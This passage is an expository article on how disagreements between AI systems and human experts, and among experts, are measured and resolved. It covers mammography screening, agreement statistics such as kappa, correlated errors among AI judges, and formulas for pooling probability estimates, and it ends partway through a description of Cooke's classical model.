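# Resolving disagreements between AI systems and human experts, and among the experts themselves

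## What counts as a disagreement, and what can settle it

People who consult an AI system often get one answer from the system and a different one from an expert. Experts also disagree with each other. In both cases, someone has to turn the conflicting judgements into one decision, and any procedure for doing so is a form of adjudication. Most of the evidence on how well these procedures work comes from medicine, because clinics often record both judgements and sometimes learn later which was right, so claims about other fields need separate evidence.

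If a radiologist calls a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) normal and a software system marks a region of the same image as highly suspicious, they disagree in the sense that the clinic cannot act on both judgements. It must either call the woman back for more tests or not. Calling this a disagreement does not imply that the software believes anything. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports many such conflicts at 12 German screening sites, where two radiologists independently read each examination. A radiologist who uses the AI viewer judges the images first. If she calls them unsuspicious but the software rates them highly suspicious, an alert marks the region, and she accepts or rejects it.

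In this arrangement, called AI as advisor, a person sees the AI's answer and then makes the decision. Among 260,739 women in the group with AI support, the alert appeared in 2,233 examinations. Radiologists accepted it in 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. The other 1,156 were overrides, in which the radiologist decided against the AI's recommendation. Accepting wrong advice is overreliance, and rejecting correct advice is underreliance. Strictly counted, the 873 accepted alerts that led to no cancer diagnosis were overreliance, although any screening programme examines many healthy women for each cancer it finds. Underreliance is harder to count, because a woman whose alert the radiologist rejected had further tests only if another reader raised a concern.

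An accepted alert sends the case to a consensus conference, where the two readers and a head radiologist look at it again before any recall. Review of a disputed case by one or more additional people is called arbitration. The conference also handled conflicts in the opposite direction. It reviewed 8,032 examinations that the software had tagged as normal, and 20 of the women in that group had cancer.

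### What the two sides differ about

An alert alone does not show what a disagreement is about. Suppose the software's score amounts to a 4% chance of cancer, and the radiologist also estimates 4% but thinks a recall is worthwhile only above 5%. Their estimates match, so the disagreement is about whether to recall the patient. Its crux, meaning the disputed premise or inference on which a disagreement depends, is the cut-off, and examining the image more closely will not settle it.

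According to *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026), uncertainty about a fact calls for inquiry, competing proposals call for deliberation, and conflicting interests may call for negotiation. This scheme comes from the study of argument, and *Types of Dialogue, Dialectical Relevance and Textual Congruity* (Walton and Macagno, 2007) explains how each kind of exchange ends. An inquiry succeeds only when all participants accept the same conclusion. Deliberation starts from a need to act, and an authority can end it with a decision that some participants still oppose. Negotiation ends in a deal, which the parties can reach without conceding that any claim is true.

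Walton and Macagno illustrate what goes wrong when people mix these up. A builder wants to lay house foundations two feet deep, and the owner thinks five feet is closer to normal. The builder offers a trade: he gave way over the steel roof girders, so now it is the owner's turn. The owner does better to ask what depth the soil and the earthquake risk require. A committee that splits the difference between a radiologist's estimate and an AI system's, merely to keep the peace, repeats the builder's mistake. (Averaging can still be sound for another reason, if the two errors partly cancel.)

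No survey or test can settle a dispute about values, because people may legitimately rank values differently. Someone entitled to choose has to decide, and in medicine that is often the patient. Mirsky and colleagues warn that a single combined recommendation can hide whose priorities prevailed. Many cases involve several kinds of dispute at once. In *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi and Jongsma describe a 68-year-old whose symptoms fit either a severe heart condition or a less urgent gastrointestinal problem. The physician suspects the latter and recommends outpatient follow-up, while the AI system reports a high probability of a cardiac event and advises immediate admission. Pozzi and Jongsma object to settling such cases only by working out which of the two knows better. Whether the heart is at fault is a question of fact that cardiac tests can largely answer. But their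 objection holds for the decision about whether to admit the patient tonight, which has to be made before anyone has that answer and also depends on free beds and on how much risk the patient will accept.

The mix varies by field. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of three debates about the risks of AI, found that the speakers disagreed more about causes and future events than about specific facts, and that values were never the largest source of conflict. Speakers often leave their values unstated, which could distort the count, though the analysis also tried to recover unstated premises. If the finding holds, settling those disputes mainly requires inquiry, but much of that inquiry concerns events that have not happened yet.

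### What an answer can be scored against

Judging which side was right requires a reference answer, either a later outcome or a label that experts agreed on. Computer scientists usually call this "ground truth". The reporting guideline *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti, 2024) advises researchers to write "reference standard" instead, because a medical label may be uncertain.

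When the outcome eventually becomes known, accuracy means the share of judgements that match it, but somebody still has to choose how long to wait. Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, calculated what share of cancers radiologists had flagged in Swedish screening data, using four follow-up periods. The share was 93% with 12 months of follow-up, 73% with 24, 54% with 36 and 33% with 48, although the radiologists' readings were the same throughout. The share falls because a short follow-up period contains mostly cancers that were diagnosed because radiologists flagged them, while a longer one adds tumours that they missed or that nobody could yet have seen. Schurz and colleagues concluded that follow-up shorter than 36 months favours radiologists over AI.

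For other questions, the only standard is the opinion of other experts. Doctors diagnose multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, partly from the percentage of plasma cells in a sample, and experienced readers classify borderline cells differently. If a dataset keeps only the majority's label, it doesn't show this disagreement. A system that scores 94% on such labels has matched the majority 94% of the time. Gitau (2026) points out in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* that this score doesn't measure how often the system matches clinical reality.

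Such a score may not even distinguish skill from guessing. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that where labels are very uncertain, an expert may do no better than someone who labels at random. Suppose 95% of experts would answer yes to a yes-or-no question. A new expert would then match the majority 95% of the time, and a coin flip would match it 50% of the time. If only 55% would answer yes, the expert's score falls to 55%, while the coin's stays at 50%.

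The reference answer can also depend partly on the AI being tested. *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists*, a commentary on a study of animal X-rays, criticises the researchers for taking the majority opinion as correct and counting the AI's own vote in that majority. An independent test avoids this problem, and a good enough one can settle what was a matter of opinion. *High Time for Pathology AI* lists laboratory tests such as molecular assays, and patient outcomes where available, as alternatives or additions to expert consensus.

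Some questions have no single right answer. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 AI-written replies to invented messages about mental health. Although the psychiatrists shared a rubric, the consistency scores between them ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the usual minimum of 0.40, and they differed most over suicide and self-harm. In interviews, they described coherent but incompatible approaches that prioritized safety, keeping the person engaged, or cultural context. Their average rating may match none of these approaches. Presenting it as an agreed answer would create a false consensus, which is apparent agreement that leaves a real conflict of reasons or evidence unresolved.

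Accuracy in such a setting can only mean following one chosen approach faithfully. But three raters are too few to show how common the problem is, and part of their dispute may rest on facts that they could not observe but researchers could test, such as whether a blunt reply drives people away.

### Sensitivity, specificity and calibration

A single accuracy figure does not distinguish between missed cases and false alarms. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a judge flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that the judge clears. In *Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Artificial Intelligence in Differentiating Ocular Surface Squamous Neoplasia*, De Luca, Menna and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT-4o, now an old model, descriptions and images of 90 growths on the surface of the eye. Tissue examination had shown that 40 were cancerous or precancerous and 50 were benign. The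 model flagged 33 of the 40, a sensitivity of 82.5%, and cleared 38 of the 50, a specificity of 76%. The researchers measured its agreement with three specialists separately from its accuracy, since a model can agree with specialists who are wrong about the tissue.

Neither rate measures how likely a flag is to be right. In that sample, 33 of the model's 45 flags were right. If a judge with the same two rates screened a population in which 6 women in 1,000 have cancer, it would flag about 5 of the 6 along with some 239 healthy women, so roughly one flag in fifty would be right. A radiologist deciding whether to override an alert therefore needs figures from a population like the one she screens.

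Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If a calibrated system gives 70% confidence to each of ten diagnoses, about seven should be correct. Leaving out the probabilities can exaggerate a disagreement. Gitau imagines a system that gives a borderline cell a 52% chance of being a plasma cell and a 48% chance of being something else, but reports only "plasma cell". A doctor who answers "something else" appears to contradict the system flatly, even though the system gave the two answers nearly equal probabilities.

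Good calibration does not make a judge useful. Software that gave every woman in the screening population above a 0.6% chance of cancer would be perfectly calibrated and no help in choosing whom to recall. (Schurz and colleagues use "calibration" in another sense, for setting the score at which a system raises a flag.)

### Why agreement can be weak evidence

Errors are correlated when two judges tend to be wrong on the same cases. Suppose two judges answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no cases and each gets 100 wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on about 10 cases and they disagree on about 180. When they agree, they are right almost 99% of the time. If their errors instead have a correlation of 0.56, both are wrong on about 60 cases and they disagree on about 79. When they agree, they are right about 93% of the time, not much better than the 90% for one judge alone. A clinic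 that reviewed only the disagreements would then miss about 60 errors instead of 10.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured that correlation in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* by asking language models to pick the better of two responses and comparing their choices with trusted labels. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were right 91–93% of the time on one dataset. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

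A standard approximation converts such a correlation into an effective number of judges:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

*n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between two judges' errors. For ten judges built from smaller models, *ρ* was 0.206, so their effective number is 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206), or about 3.5. The effective number for the three leading models is 1.4. The formula measures how much statistical information the judges provide about an average error rate, and Hossain and colleagues caution that it does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be. When they added five weaker models to six leading ones, the effective number doubled from 1.9 to 3.8, but the mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models.

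Agreement supports an answer only to the extent that the second judge would have answered differently if the first had been wrong. Two judges who learned from the same material may have learned the same mistakes, so the second adds little. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) offers some support for this explanation. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one dataset, compared with 13% expected by chance, and models from the same developer did so more often. But more accurate models also did so more often. Hossain and colleagues predicted a stronger correlation within model families but did not find it on their main dataset. There is therefore better evidence that models make the same mistakes than that shared training material is the cause.

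Difficult questions can produce the same pattern. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), all 32 models contradicted the human label on 38 items of one dataset, when fewer than one such item would be expected if the models' disagreements with the label were independent. Some of those items may be unusually hard, and on others the human label may be wrong.

People and AI systems can also miss the same things. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* tested software on Norwegian screening records and counted the highest-scoring 3% of examinations as flagged. The software flagged 81.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening but only 19.0% of interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds. Some of those tumours were probably invisible at the time, so the figures do not prove that the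 software and radiologists miss the same visible cancers, but they do show that a "normal" result from the software after a radiologist's gives less reassurance than an independent second reading would.

### Who judges first, who sees what, and who or what decides

Judges may work separately, after which a formula combines their answers (pooling) or another person, judging independently, settles a two-way split (a tiebreaker). They may instead see each other's answers and discuss them, or argue the dispute out under set rules. When AI acts as an advisor, the person who sees the advice decides, and in arbitration the reviewers decide. Track records can determine how much weight each judge gets, or when a case passes from the AI to a person or from one judge to another (deferral). Rules of authority specify who makes the final decision. It also matters when judges see the AI's output and how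 much of it they see. In the German study, the radiologist judged before any alert appeared, but her worklist already marked the examinations that the software considered normal, so she could infer that it had not considered an unmarked one normal. By contrast, *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which radiologists did not see the AI's results and a high AI score sent an examination to the consensus conference even if neither radiologist had selected it.

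## Why experts disagree and how it is measured

The simplest measure of disagreement between two experts is the share of cases on which their answers differ. That share is hard to interpret by itself, because some agreement happens by chance. Two readers who each called 95% of mammograms normal at random would agree on about 90% of them.

### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa corrects for luck by comparing the agreement that two readers reach with the agreement that chance would produce. Suppose two readers judge the same 100 cases:

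| | Reader B: yes | Reader B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A: yes | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Reader A: no | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 80 cases, so their observed agreement is 0.80. Each reader says yes to 30% of cases. If they handed out those answers without regard to the cases, both would say yes on 0.30 × 0.30 = 9% of them and both would say no on 0.70 × 0.70 = 49%. Chance agreement is therefore 0.58. Kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the readers covered:

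kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means the readers agree on every case, and 0 means they agree only as often as they would by chance. A related statistic, Fleiss' kappa, measures agreement among more than two readers.

Researchers often describe these values with adjectives, but the adjectives vary. *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, 2023) uses a scale for Cohen's kappa on which 0.52 is "weak". *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) follows a scale from 1977 and calls a Fleiss' kappa of 0.43 "moderate".

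Doctors' kappa values are often lower than either. Sylolypavan and colleagues list earlier findings of 0.34 for pathologists diagnosing certain breast lesions, 0.28 for psychiatrists diagnosing major depression, and 0.085 for clinical annotators looking for pneumonia in chest X-ray reports. Because kappa also depends on how common a condition is, the lowest value doesn't necessarily mean that pneumonia is the hardest of the three to recognise.

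To see why, take two readers who each have a sensitivity and a specificity of 90% and whose errors are independent. They agree on 82% of cases whatever the population. Their kappa still changes a great deal:

| Share of patients with the condition | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 5% | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| 1% | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.07 |

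The readers are equally skilled in every row. When the condition is rare, both readers mostly say no, so chance alone produces most of their agreement. The lower kappa still carries some information, because a second reader confirms 82% of the first reader's yes answers when half the patients have the condition, but only 36% when 5% have it. Kappa therefore describes a pair of readers in a particular population, and a clinic cannot assume the same figure applies to a different population.

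The same effect appears in real data. Borgohain and Mariathas had three AI models classify grading criteria as factual, procedural or normative. The models' agreement was 0.80, as in the first example, but they classified most criteria as normative, which raised chance agreement to 0.65 and lowered kappa to 0.43.

Kappa also does not show the direction of a disagreement. If reader A had said yes and reader B no on all 20 of the split cases in the first table, A would have said yes 40 times and B only 20, yet kappa would have risen slightly, to 0.55. Publishing the full table along with kappa makes the direction visible. On a graded scale, ordinary kappa counts a disagreement between neighbouring grades as heavily as one between opposite ends, which weighted versions correct. Like any measure of agreement, kappa does not show whether the readers are right.

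### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Two pairs of readers with the same kappa may disagree for different reasons. In *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein define noise as unwanted variation in judgements that should ideally be identical, and divide it into three types. Level noise is the difference between judges' averages, as when one doctor is generally stricter than another. Pattern noise comes from judges' differing reactions to particular cases. Occasion noise is the variation in one judge's answers to the same case at different times.

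Imagine two doctors who score how ill two patients are, from 0 to 10:

| | Patient 1 | Patient 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| Doctor B | 3 | 5 | 4 |

Doctor A's average score is two points higher than Doctor B's, which is level noise. If that were the only difference, A would give both patients a 6 and B would give both a 4. Instead, A scores patient 1 a point higher and patient 2 a point lower than that, while B does the reverse. This difference is pattern noise, and it may arise because A worries more about a fast heart rate, which only patient 1 has. The average squared distance between each score and that patient's mean score is 2, and level noise and pattern noise each contribute 1.

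Now suppose A sees patient 1's chart again a week later and gives a 5. That change is occasion noise. We couldn't have detected it from the table alone, because each doctor scored each patient only once, and a passing mood would look the same as a lasting concern about heart rates. Occasion noise can be large. In a study cited by Borgohain and Mariathas, pathologists looked twice at the same breast biopsies. For atypia, a borderline category, their second diagnosis matched their first only 53% of the time.

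These kinds of noise need different remedies. A clinic that knows one doctor is stricter can adjust for it. Averaging several judgements by the same doctor reduces occasion noise but not the effect of her stable reactions, which only other doctors' judgements can offset. Some of what the book counts as pattern noise may be knowledge. If A is right about fast heart rates, bringing her scores into line with B's would make them less accurate.

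### Physician disagreement in HealthBench

Borgohain and Mariathas looked for the sources of such variation in HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of AI answers to health questions. They used 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. A case is one conversation, one AI reply and one of 34 grading criteria, and each physician marked the criterion as met or not met. Physicians marked the criterion as met 77% of the time and disagreed on 22.5% of cases, which gives a kappa of a little under 0.4 by the formula above.

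They then fitted a statistical model that treats each mark as the sum of an overall average, the physician's leniency, the criterion's difficulty, and a remainder. Leniency, which corresponds to level noise, accounted for only 2.4% of the variance in the marks, while difficulty accounted for 15.8% and the remainder for 81.8%. Removing the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

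Borgohain and Mariathas overstate the noise by equating the 81.8%, which they describe as case-level variance, with pattern noise plus occasion noise. Their model has no separate term for the case, so the remainder also includes differences that physicians agree about, such as the difference between a reply that plainly meets a criterion and one that plainly fails it.

By a rough calculation, about 61% of the variance in grades comes from physicians disagreeing over the same case, including a small part due to leniency, and about 23% comes from differences between cases under the same criterion. With "met" scored as 1 and "not met" as 0, the variance between physicians grading the same case is half the share of pairs who disagree, or about 0.11, and the total variance is 0.18.

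It was difficult to predict which cases would divide the physicians. The criterion explained only 3.6–6.9% of the variance in disagreement. A model that used simple features, such as the length of the reply and the wording of the criterion, ranked a disputed case above an undisputed one 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Borgohain and Mariathas contrast this with earlier work on photographs of the retina, in which a model achieved 78%. Image grading is more standardised, and a blurred or borderline image may be easier to recognise in advance than a debatable sentence.

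The most informative result concerns uncertainty. For 8,526 of the cases, physicians had separately agreed on a label for the conversation. They labeled some conversations as containing reducible uncertainty, such as missing context or an ambiguous question, and others as containing only irreducible uncertainty, where medicine has no clear answer.

| Label | Cases | Disagreement rate | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
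|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 (baseline) |
| Irreducible only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 (0.82–1.25) |
| Any reducible | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 (2.13–3.06) |

The odds of a dispute are the number of disputed cases divided by the number of undisputed ones. They are 28.0 to 72.0 for reducible uncertainty, about two and a half times as high as the 13.2 to 86.8 for no uncertainty.

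### What the small explained variance permits one to conclude

The labels explain only 3.4% of the variance in disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas infer from this and similar figures that much of the limit on agreement is structural, meaning that better-designed questions would not remove it, but the 3.4% only weakly supports that inference.

Exactly two physicians graded 94.1% of the cases, so whether a case counts as disputed depends heavily on which two graded it. If 30% of all physicians would mark a reply as failing, two physicians chosen at random will disagree 42% of the time. Even someone who knew the 30% exactly could not predict whether a particular pair would disagree. A complete account of what divides physicians would therefore still leave much of the variance in disagreement unexplained.

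A small share of explained variance can also correspond to a large practical effect. If cases with reducible uncertainty had the same 13.2% disagreement rate as those with none, the number of disputed cases in this set would fall by 31%, from about 1,640 to about 1,130. The 31% figure is more useful than the 3.4% to someone designing a benchmark or a referral form.

The 31% figure depends on the assumption that missing information causes the disagreement, which the data cannot establish. Conversations that lack context probably also attract different criteria, such as whether the reply asks the user for more details. HealthBench groups its cases into seven themes, and the one about seeking context had the highest disagreement rate, 30.0%. Physicians may simply differ about when a reply should ask. An experiment could test whether missing information is the cause by adding the missing facts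 to half of the conversations and having physicians grade both versions.

The interval for irreducible uncertainty runs from 0.82 to 1.25, which rules out a doubling of the odds but not a modest effect. The result also concerns the grading of replies, and doctors who would treat a patient differently may still agree that a reply acknowledged the uncertainty. It therefore does not show that doctors agree about treatment when medicine has no clear answer.

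The unexplained disagreement may still be explainable. No physician graded the same case twice, so the data cannot separate lasting differences of view from occasion noise (variation in how the same physician grades a case at different times). Borgohain and Mariathas suggest, by analogy with the biopsy study, that occasion noise might make up 20–40% of the unexplained part, but they did not measure it. Repeat grading would measure it and help identify the disputes worth discussing, since some disagreements survive discussion and others are slips that the same doctor would correct on a second look.

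### How expert disagreement passes into AI systems

When developers train a system on experts' labels, the choice of expert can determine what the system recommends. Sylolypavan and colleagues showed this in 2023 with small classifiers, far simpler than today's language models. Eleven intensive-care consultants in Glasgow had each graded the same 60 patient records from A (stable) to E (severely unstable), using six values such as heart rate, blood pressure and the dose of adrenaline. The researchers trained a separate model on each consultant's grades. The 11 models' answers differed more than they would have if the consultants' judgements had been interchangeable.

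In the internal validation, Fleiss' kappa was 0.383. The researchers then ran the models on 2,600 records from an outside intensive-care database, where Fleiss' kappa was 0.236. The average Cohen's kappa between two models on the outside data was 0.255, and individual pairs ranged from −0.01 to 0.48. The 0.255 is not directly comparable with the 0.383 because they come from different versions of kappa.

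Even that comparison is flawed, because kappa depends on the mix of cases and the outside records were an unusual mix. Half covered a patient's last hour before leaving intensive care alive, and half covered a patient's last hour of life. This may explain part of the drop.

The consultants' differences are not the only reason their models disagree. When the researchers tested each model against its own consultant's grades, it scored between 0.50 and 0.77, where 1 would be a perfect match. With 60 examples to learn from, the models made errors of their own. Their differences would still matter on a ward. One consultant's model identified the fewest of the patients who were about to leave alive, and two others identified the most. A hospital that installed one of these models would also adopt its degree of caution, probably without knowing it.

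Sylolypavan and colleagues found no clear "super expert" whose labels could serve as the standard, and training on the majority's label consistently produced suboptimal models. They usually did better by first checking how well a model could reproduce each consultant's grades, then forming a consensus only from the consultants whose grades were easy to learn. However, this method could favor a consultant who applied one simple but wrong rule, because those grades would also be very easy to learn. Another alternative to the majority vote is to model each annotator's errors statistically.

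Language models learn from large quantities of text instead of one doctor's grades, and medical texts contain conflicting recommendations. In a 2026 study in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, Dean Ariel, Guy Laban and a colleague tested how six models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI handle such conflicts. The test used 15 recommendations from Choosing Wisely, a campaign against tests and treatments of little value. For each recommendation, the researchers wrote ten scenarios in which the patient did not need the test or treatment and five in which they did, according to UA.News' *Israeli study finds AI advised unnecessary ultrasounds in 42.8% of responses*. For example, a young man whose back hurts after moving furniture does not need a scan, but a woman with new back pain at night and a history of breast cancer may.

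The models advised against necessary care in 0.6% of answers and advised unnecessary care in 5.4%. For eight of the 15 recommendations, they never suggested unnecessary care. Most of the unnecessary care was in two topics, ultrasound for small thyroid nodules found by chance (42.8% of answers) and routine electrocardiograms for people at low risk (28.3%). Since every recommendation had the same number of scenarios, these two account for almost nine in ten of the answers that advised unnecessary care.

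The American Thyroid Association and the American College of Radiology disagree about which small thyroid nodules need an ultrasound. A model that recommends one may therefore be following a recognised guideline, and its answer is an error only by the standard the researchers chose. Most of the electrocardiogram recommendations, however, came in scenarios where the patient mentioned palpitations, which can justify the test, so the fault may lie partly with the scenarios. Only the thyroid result therefore clearly fits the claim that models err where guidelines conflict.

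The rate of unnecessary recommendations on identical cases also varied from model to model, from below 10% to 80%, Laban told The Jewish Chronicle (*AI chatbots can identify unnecessary medical tests*). But ynet's *שואלים את הצ'אט אם להיבדק?* reports that each model rarely changed its recommendation when the researchers asked it the same question three times. In the terms of *Noise*, occasion noise was low and level noise on the contested questions was high. A doctor who repeats a question to one model would therefore get a consistent answer without learning that another model would advise the opposite.

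Ariel thinks the models hesitate where doctors do because they learned medicine from doctors' writing. This is plausible, but the study examined the models' answers, not their training data. It also used neutral questions from a doctor's point of view, so it does not show how the models would respond to an anxious patient who insists on a test.

Disagreement among experts also affects how developers grade AI systems. HealthBench uses the language model GPT-4.1 to grade replies. Borgohain and Mariathas report that its agreement with physicians ranged from 55% to 75%, the same range as physicians' agreement with each other. This figure doesn't show whether the grader is making mistakes or siding with a reasonable minority. Borgohain and Mariathas recommend reporting results separately for cases where physicians agree and cases where they are divided. Low agreement with physicians on the undisputed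 cases would be much stronger evidence that the grader is at fault.

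## Combining experts' estimates by formula

When two experts give different probabilities for the same event, the quickest way to reach one number is to compute it. Statisticians have proposed several formulas for this, and they can give quite different results. Suppose a doctor puts the probability that a patient has a certain disease at 0.9 and an AI system puts it at 0.5. The linear opinion pool is the weighted average of the estimates:

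linear pool = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + …

The weights *w* add up to 1. With equal weights, the result is (0.9 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.70.

The logarithmic opinion pool works with odds. The doctor's 0.9 corresponds to odds of 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 and the system's 0.5 to odds of 1. With equal weights, the pooled odds are the geometric mean, √(9 × 1) = 3, which corresponds to a probability of 0.75. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that this amounts to averaging the logarithms of the odds.

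On the log-odds scale, the step from 0.5 to 0.9 is about as long as the step from 0.9 to 0.99, so estimates near 0 or 1 strongly influence the logarithmic pool. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives the example of 0.001 and 0.5, whose logarithmic pool is about 0.03. Their average is about 0.25. An estimate of exactly 0 makes the logarithmic pool 0 whatever the other experts think. That makes sense if the expert has conclusive evidence, but it is dangerous with software that produces extreme probabilities from weak evidence.

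The two pools can also differ when nobody is extreme. In an example from *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, one forecaster gives three possible answers 60%, 36% and 4%, and another gives them 75%, 5% and 20%. Averaging gives the first answer 67.5%. The logarithmic pool gives it 75%, matching the more confident forecaster, because each of the other answers has one forecaster who considers it very unlikely.

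For a yes-or-no decision, the choice of formula may not matter. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) prove in *Every pooling rule has its world* that the equal-weight linear and logarithmic pools of two estimates always fall on the same side of 50%. But many decisions use a different cut-off. If a clinic recalls women whose chance of cancer is above 5%, two readers might estimate one woman's chance at 0.1% and 15%. The linear pool, which is the average, is 7.6%, so the clinic would recall her. The logarithmic pool is 1.3%, so it would not.

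### Shared and separate evidence

Averaging is exactly right in some situations. Tammet and colleagues imagine a question about "Cambridge" that could mean the English city or the one in Massachusetts. If both readings are equally likely, and a claim has a 30% chance of being true of one city and an 80% chance for the other, its overall chance of being true is the average, 55%.

When two experts assess the same patient, their estimates together can justify more confidence than either does alone. Suppose half of all such patients have the disease. The doctor reads a scan, the AI system analyses a blood test, and the two tests' errors are unrelated. If each reports a probability of 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1, multiplying the odds gives 16 to 1, a probability of about 0.94. Averaging would give 0.8, which ignores the evidence added by the second test.

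By the same reasoning, the combined estimate for 0.9 and 0.5 is 0.90. The system's 0.5 is simply the rate of disease among these patients, so its blood test was uninformative and gives the doctor no reason to lower her estimate. But if only 10% of such patients have the disease, a report of 0.5 is strong evidence, because it raises the odds from 1/9 to 1. The general formula multiplies the experts' odds and divides once by the odds that they both started from, since each report already includes them:

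combined odds = *o*₁ × *o*₂ × (1 − *π*) / *π*

If the starting probability *π* is 0.1, the combined odds are 9 × 1 × 9 = 81, a probability of 0.99. The same two reports can therefore justify anything from 0.70 to 0.99, depending on what they mean and what evidence they are based on.

Extremizing is a compromise between averaging the log-odds and multiplying the odds. It raises the pooled odds to a power greater than 1, which moves the estimate away from 0.5. In the first example, raising the pooled odds of 3 to the power 1.5 gives about 5.2, a probability of 0.84. A power of 1 leaves the logarithmic pool unchanged. With two experts, a power of 2 is the same as multiplying their odds, which is correct when their evidence is entirely separate and the starting probability is one half.

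If the doctor and the system read the same scan and report 0.8 for the same reasons, their combined estimate should stay at 0.8. Extremizing it would count the scan twice. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) shows that the right amount of extremizing shrinks as experts share more information, and that sometimes the pooled estimate should instead be made less extreme, which is called anti-extremizing.

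Partial overlap is harder to correct for. Tammet and colleagues simulated two sources that had one observation in common and one each of their own. The best power was 1.2, but no power removed the error, because the right correction depends on what each source observed in each case. They also measured the cost of choosing the wrong formula by having simulated gamblers bet on the pooled probabilities. With separate evidence, a gambler who averaged the estimates had a growth rate 21% below the best possible. On the ambiguous question, a gambler who multiplied the odds lost money, while one who averaged made a profit.

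These simulations assume that the analyst knows how the estimates arose, which she usually doesn't. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) offers a partial justification for extremizing anyway. A small push towards the extremes is more likely to improve the estimate from a related pool than to worsen it, under the paper's statistical model of how experts' information overlaps, but this does not justify a large push.

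An analyst with past cases can choose the power that would have worked best on them. But that power depends on how confident the experts are as well as how much their evidence overlaps. If two experts have separate evidence but each reports log-odds twice as large as the evidence warrants, the correct power is 1, the same as for two well-calibrated experts who share all their evidence. A power fitted to one panel may therefore fail when a member is replaced.

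### Pools of people and AI systems

Averaging a forecaster's estimate with a less accurate forecaster's can still reduce error. If the two forecasters' errors are independent, their simple average has a smaller typical error than the better forecaster alone as long as the weaker one's typical error is less than 1.73 times as large. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the limit falls to 1.30 times. These calculations use squared errors and assume that neither forecaster is consistently too high or too low. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of AI forecasting, similarly reports that a weaker forecaster whose errors are different can add more than a stronger one who repeats what the pool already contains.

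People and language models may complement each other in this way. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that Abels and Lenaerts (2025) tested groups of 2 to 16 members and found that mixed groups outperformed both all-human and all-AI groups. The AI models were individually more accurate, but the people's answers were more varied. In an earlier experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues (2024), showing language models the median human forecast improved their accuracy by 17–28%, but averaging the human and machine forecasts worked better.

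Combining estimates from people and AI models does not always beat the best single forecaster. For the draft paper *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) asked language models, 346 managers and three trained investors to predict which of 30 technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter would raise the most money. The projects were still collecting money, so nobody could know the answers. The human forecasters' rankings correlated with the final ranking at 0.04 to 0.45, while those of the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, correlated at 0.74. No combination of models, people or both did better than that model.

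Given such a large gap in skill, this result is what the error calculation predicts. However, the researchers could identify the best model only after the projects had closed, while an investor would have to choose one beforehand. Thirty projects is also a small sample. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval around 0.74 runs from about 0.5 to 0.87, so the winning model may have been partly lucky. A pool protects against choosing the wrong model, even when the pool does worse than the model that turns out to be best.

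### Cooke's classical model

Giving experts equal weight wastes information if they differ in skill. The classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke set out in 1991, weights experts by their performance on a test. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) describes the procedure, which experts have used to estimate, for example, how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea level.

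The analyst first writes seed questions, whose answers she knows and the experts do not. The questions should come from the experts' own field, since performance on general trivia does not predict performance there. Each expert answers every question with three numbers: a value she thinks the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and a value she thinks the truth has a 5% chance of exceeding.

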